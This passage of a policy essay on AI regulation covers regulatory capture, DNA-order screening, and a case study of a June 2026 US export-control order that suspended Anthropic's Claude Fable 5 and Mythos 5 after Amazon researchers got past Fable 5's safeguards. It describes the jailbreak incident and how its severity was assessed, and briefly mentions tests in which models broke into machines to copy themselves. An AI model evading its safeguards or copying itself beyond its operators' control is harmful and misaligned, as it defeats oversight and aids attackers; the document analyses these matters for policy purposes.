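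Guha and colleagues identify a more general problem, regulatory mismatch, in which a proposed rule doesn't serve the goal its supporters give for it. An example would be requiring a licence to train large models because chatbots invent court cases, which small models also do. Stanford HAI's brief adds that a single AI agency could duplicate or contradict the work of existing regulators. A hospital might then get conflicting answers about a diagnostic tool from a medical regulator and the AI agency.

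David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is about both motive and effect. Anthropic can afford lawyers, evaluators and security staff, so strict rules would hurt it less than they would hurt a new competitor. Amodei answered a similar suspicion by saying that banning Chinese models would protect American companies from competition, "but that has never been my goal". Nobody can check his motives, but anyone can check how a particular rule divides its costs among developers. If complying costs every developer $20 million a year, that is 0.4% of sales for a company with annual sales of $5 billion and 40% for one with sales of $50 million. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can point out that its duties grow with revenue and spending, which removes much of this problem.

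Companies on the other side also have strong commercial interests. Nvidia, which signed the letter defending open weights, sells chips to people who run those models. OpenAI and Google compete with Anthropic. A company's interest is a good reason to examine its argument closely, whichever side it takes, but it doesn't show whether the rule would work.

Capture would be most direct if a licensing agency took its standards from the companies it licensed. An agency can make this less likely by publishing its standards and its reasons for each decision, and by letting small developers and independent researchers challenge them. The licence requirement could also expire unless legislators renewed it, so that its supporters would have to show what it had achieved.

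### Controls on DNA orders

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from commercial suppliers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who the customer is. This screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from Claude, a downloaded Chinese model or a textbook, so it doesn't depend on how far open models trail closed ones or whether anyone has removed a model's safeguards.

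*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that much better screening software and serious identity checks could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs. It predicts that these measures would protect less once AI can help specialists design new weapons. A supplier can fairly easily recognise a dangerous sequence that resembles one scientists have already studied, but a new design might not resemble any of those.

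Screening also has gaps today. Where it is voluntary, a customer refused by one supplier may find another that checks less carefully, perhaps abroad. Some laboratories make DNA on their own machines, so they order less of it. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a study in *Science* that found AI-related weaknesses in the screening software and helped repair them. And screening can't stop an attacker who uses a germ found in nature.

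A law could require every supplier to screen orders, cover the machines as well as the suppliers, and fund regular updates. Inspectors could place harmless test orders to find suppliers that don't screen. Screening would burden one small industry and a limited number of customers, whereas a model licence affects everyone who uses the model. That makes screening the better first step against biological weapons, although it doesn't replace rules for models. In the expert survey, the largest reduction in risk came from combining screening with safeguards on the models.

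Controls on nuclear material and the ingredients of chemical weapons work on the same principle. They can't stop a cyberattack, because the attacker doesn't need to buy any suspicious material. A model doesn't need such materials to copy itself either, but it does need suitable chips, so a cloud company that checks its customers' identities might stop a model from renting a machine. That check fails if the model breaks into someone else's machine, as the models in Palisade Research's tests did.

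## A licence requirement in practice: the US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreigner use its two newest models without a licence. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the requirement 18 days later. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

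### From release to withdrawal

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out such a step. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical version in late May. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

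Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing. However, the clause doesn't forbid licensing under another law, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' existing powers.

The scheme did not yet exist on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that passed requests about hacking or sensitive biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders. As Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), less than three months earlier the company had thought that no existing safeguards were good enough to release a model this capable to the public.

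Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) uses sources on both sides to reconstruct what followed. On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies had called by Friday morning. An official says the administration then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says that in a 1 p.m. call the administration gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, with no details of the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

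News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes the letter's main sentence. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence to give either model to any "foreign person" anywhere in the world. The rule covered a British hospital and Anthropic's own foreign engineers in California. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, threatened civil and criminal penalties.

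Lutnick apparently meant to force a complete shutdown. Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening, in which Dario Amodei said the order meant that Anthropic could not have the model out and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

The two sides then talked daily for two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, and the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

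### The legal instrument

Export rules usually work through published lists of goods, technologies and destinations. With an "is-informed" letter, the Commerce Department instead privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the lists don't cover. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department often sends such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world, however, was unprecedented.

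The department relied on two grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows the department to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

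Lawyers doubted that either ground covers remote access. When somebody in Toronto uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on a server, and only a question and an answer cross the border. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department's export bureau treated remote use of software as outside the rules, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. This suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power.

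Mayer Brown also objects that the law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, but Lutnick's letter did not identify that item. It adds that the military-intelligence regulation is about particular countries, yet the licence requirement applied equally to Canada and Britain. But the firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services.

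Members of Congress also questioned the procedure. Two Democrats and two Republicans put 12 questions to Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 law requires before it controls an emerging technology, and if not, what allowed it to skip that process. One of the Republicans, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

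Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. It asked a judge to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion said that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its product, and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic would probably win a similar case if a judge ruled on the merits, but that suing would end most of its hope of a negotiated settlement.

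Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No court ruled on whether the letter was lawful, so the department could send another on the same theory. A short order is hard to challenge because it may end before a judge can rule.

### The danger the order was meant to address

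Lutnick gave no reason for the requirement in his letter. The law he cited concerned foreign military intelligence, but a bypassed safeguard had prompted the order. Such a bypass could help American criminals as much as Chinese spies.

Officials and their allies later gave several reasons for the controls. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, said that the bypass gave people access to a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The same article cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and feared that the group might copy the model. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" had led to the controls (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'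 triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

These are three different problems. Better filters might deal with a bypass, but they would do nothing about stolen access to Mythos. No test of a model can show whether its developer is reckless.

A testable version of the claim is that a person who gets past Fable 5's safeguards can find and exploit software flaws that the same person could not exploit with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8. Mowshowitz proposed roughly the right experiment. Testers would take real software with unpatched flaws that Mythos could exploit and the older models could not. Some people would attack it with Fable 5 and the reported bypass, others would use the older models, and none would know in advance where the flaws were. Any extra successes with Fable 5 would measure the uplift.

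### What the evidence showed

Amazon gave the government its findings in a private report, so outsiders had to rely on people who had read it or heard about it. Administration officials told Fox Business that the bypass had unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic contradicted that account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), from the night of the shutdown, which describes a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, previously known flaws.

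In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, Anthropic later acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which made the finding look somewhat more serious. The company still said that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work.

The outside evidence mostly supports Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She did not work for Anthropic, but Anthropic had shown her the report. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before the release without finding a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. One might still have existed, and Anthropic itself had said that preventing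 universal bypasses completely was probably impossible.

Anthropic also ran Amazon's examples on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models. If these results are right, Fable 5's output in those examples added almost no risk, because anyone it refused could have asked another model. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong interest in making Fable 5 available again.

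The government's defenders can answer that the bypass matters even though its output was harmless. Mowshowitz, who rejects this argument, compares the situation to a bear that gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers. The cage is still broken. The underlying model could do much more than its rivals. In tests of complete cyberattacks, Mythos 5 succeeded more than twice as often as Opus 4.8. A bypass that gets only routine help from a weak model might therefore get something far worse from Fable 5.

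Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a wide safety margin around the dangerous ones. The company replied that Amazon's researchers got into this margin but did not reach the dangerous abilities beyond it.

The published comparisons are good evidence of what the bypass had produced by 12 June, but weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could have done with it by July, which the proposed experiment would have measured.

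### Whether the measure fitted the risk

A licence rule based on nationality makes little sense as a response to a faulty filter, because it leaves every American free to exploit the fault. The rule worked only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality and had to exclude them all. If the company had been able to verify nationality, Fable 5 would have stayed available to about 340 million Americans with its safeguards unchanged.

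Including Mythos 5 is also hard to explain. Its users were the trusted defenders, who already had the abilities that the bypass was supposed to unlock. Officials may have included it because unauthorised people had accessed an earlier version in April, using information from a data breach. But that was an account security problem, and officials could have asked Anthropic to tighten access without cutting off legitimate users.

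Anthropic says Fable 5 had been deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Their loss was limited because Opus 4.8 and the company's other models remained available. Businesses had a harder time, since many had built Claude into tools that choose a model automatically. Greenberg Traurig advised them to trace every such integration and identify which foreign employees or contractors could use it to reach the models, even indirectly.

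Defenders lost more. The organisations on Lutnick's list lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, and Glasswing's foreign partners lost it for longer. If attackers get an equivalent open-weight model four to seven months after a closed one is released, two weeks is roughly a tenth of the defenders' head start. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that companies had been using the restricted model to find flaws and test their defences, and that the order further reduced the dwindling time they had to do so. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that allied countries' cyber capabilities suffered too. The British prime minister asked for an exemption, and the administration refused.

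No one knows how many flaws went unrepaired as a result, or how many attacks the shutdown prevented, if any. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Their companies use these models, so they had an interest in regaining access, but they also knew better than most people how the models were helping defenders.

### What changed before the withdrawal

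Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The filter also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming and pass them to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards as well, its view counts against the claim that Fable 5 had been unsafe.

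Anthropic made promises too. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement adds early government access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and computing power for government tests. Most of these promises concern future models and have little to do with the flaw that Amazon found, so the order had become a way to bargain over how Anthropic releases models in general.

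Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are not public, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic is keeping them.

One product of the episode may prove useful to other developers. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the seriousness of a bypass, based on four questions:

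- How much further does it take an attacker than existing tools, including weaker models?
- For how many kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
- How easily can other people find the technique?

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first question, which is about marginal risk, and on the second. It might do worse on the last two, because Anthropic had told officials that the bypass was relatively simple. A scale like this would have shown the two sides where they disagreed in June, though it would not have ended the argument.

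### The case for the government and the case against

The best argument for the government's action is its speed. On Thursday night it received a warning about a model with exceptional hacking ability, and by Friday night nobody could use that model. An agency that had to publish a draft rule and wait for comments would have taken months. If the bypass had been as bad as officials feared, each day of delay could have given attackers exploits, and a later order could not have undone that. Officials had to decide before they could know how serious the problem was.

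They could also point to Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos. In a post quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the security researcher Peter Girnus argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a weapon, a government will eventually believe it.

Anthropic's conduct is in dispute. Sacks says the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that he refused, and that officials then acted "reluctantly". Anthropic's side says the company was in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. Sources told Fox Business that the government had described this release as the first test of the new executive order, and Uren cites an official's claim that Anthropic had declined to delay it. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and heard no objection,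 and Mowshowitz had seen no official criticise the original decision to release.

Some critics of the order, including Mowshowitz, think Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked, although Mowshowitz considers the technical complaint baseless. A voluntary pause of a few days would have done far less damage than the shutdown did, and Mythos 5 might have stayed available to defenders. But a developer that withdraws a product whenever an official asks, without hearing the evidence, has in effect accepted a licensing system with no rules.

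Critics object most to the secrecy. The department did not publish its letter, so other developers could not learn what would make their own models unacceptable. Just Security notes that the secrecy also encouraged people to suspect a grudge. The Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denies any connection, and the public evidence doesn't establish one.

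The Cato Institute argues that if the danger was advanced hacking ability, the government should also have restricted other companies' models that had it. An official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. That could be a reasonable standard, but the official stated it anonymously, after the order, and without saying how anyone would measure the level. OpenAI's restricted release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later suggests that the administration began to treat other developers similarly. One person familiar with the matter told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime." The administration acted by private request, which a company cannot easily appeal.

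### What a statutory process would have changed

Anthropic said on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The table compares what happened with what such a law could require.

| | The June order | A statutory process |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | None in the letter | A written finding that states the danger and summarises the evidence |
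| Standard | None published | A level of ability or harm, announced in advance and the same for every developer |
| Who loses access | All foreigners, and in practice everyone | Users of the faulty product, with exceptions for defenders |
| Duration | Until further notice | A fixed period that officials can extend only with a new finding |
| Challenge | Private talks or an ordinary lawsuit | A hearing within days and review by a court |
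| Restoring access | Promises with undisclosed terms | Published conditions |

None of these requirements would have stopped officials from acting on the Friday. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let the secretary suspend a model at once, and for longer than this shutdown lasted. But he would first have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and a bypass that revealed minor, known flaws would probably not have qualified. If Amazon's report contained something worse, he would have had to include it in the finding, at least in classified form, where a judge could examine it.

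A requirement to compare models would have helped most. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had checked that GPT-5.5 could match the abilities described in the report. CAISI could have repeated that check over the weekend. If it had got the same result, officials would have had to restrict GPT-5.5 as well, or explain why Fable 5 was different.

The Commerce Department could make some of these improvements without Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a temporary control listing the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know which models were covered. But in August senators were still asking the administration which laws it intended to use for such restrictions and which officials would decide on them (Office of Senator Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026).
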